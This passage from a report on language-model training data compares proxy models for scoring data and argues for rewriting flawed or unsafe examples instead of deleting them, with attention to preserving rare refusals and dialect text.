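IProX did better than a ready-made model in every family, but its smallest proxies gained only 0.2 to 1.5 points, and most of them were larger than the ready-made models. For Llama 3.2, building a proxy and scoring the data took 43 to 51 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for the ready-made model and 90 for the full target. Quality drops sharply under heavy compression, so the method can't shrink a model very far and would not produce a proxy a thousand times smaller than its target.

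None of these tests measured safety. A more faithful proxy also won't make up for a reference set with too few safety prompts.

The compression itself could neglect rare examples, since the formula above averages over a sample. Chen and colleagues used only 0.1% of the data for this stage, or about 15 examples from Dolly. If refusals made up 0.3% of the data, a random sample of 15 would have only about a 4% chance of including one. Adding refusals and dialect to the sample might help, since making the sample less varied in a related experiment lowered the average score from 47.5 to 46.5.

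### Rewriting instead of deleting

Some examples contain useful material but have flaws that would cause a filter to remove them. A badly written forum post may explain an important drug interaction, or a borderline request may be paired with a bad answer. Instead of deleting such examples, a developer can have a model rewrite the weak part, then check that the meaning and the decision to answer or decline are unchanged.

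When an edge case has a bad answer, it often makes sense to keep the prompt and replace the answer. *DataRx* (2026) describes UnsafeChain, a dataset built by selecting hard prompts that consistently led models to give unsafe answers, then correcting those answers. A filter that dropped the pairs because of their unsafe answers would have lost the prompts too.

In the medical experiment from *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, restructured answers did far less damage to Llama 3's refusals than the original answers did, which shows that rewriting can affect safety. But the experiment didn't compare rewriting answers with deleting them, so it only weakly supports rewriting as a way to save rare refusals.

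Rewriting can also make varied examples more alike. When Cui and colleagues asked a model to turn harmful prompts into harmless ones, it kept adding words such as "safe" and "legal" or setting the request in a film. The researchers had to forbid these shortcuts and give the model varied examples. A model that rewrites 300 refusals could give them all the same structure and tone, and a later deduplication step might remove most of them.

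The compute needed depends on how much text developers rewrite. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 3 × 10^19 operations to read and rewrite a billion tokens, roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Rewriting 5 trillion discarded tokens would take more than half of that pretraining compute. Developers could therefore rewrite a small set of rare examples but probably not everything a filter rejects, so they would still need a way to find the rare ones.

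Rewriting fails most clearly with dialect. Turning a post in African American Language into standard English would preserve its content, such as advice about a faulty gearbox, but remove the dialect. The dataset needs to reserve room for such posts in their original form.
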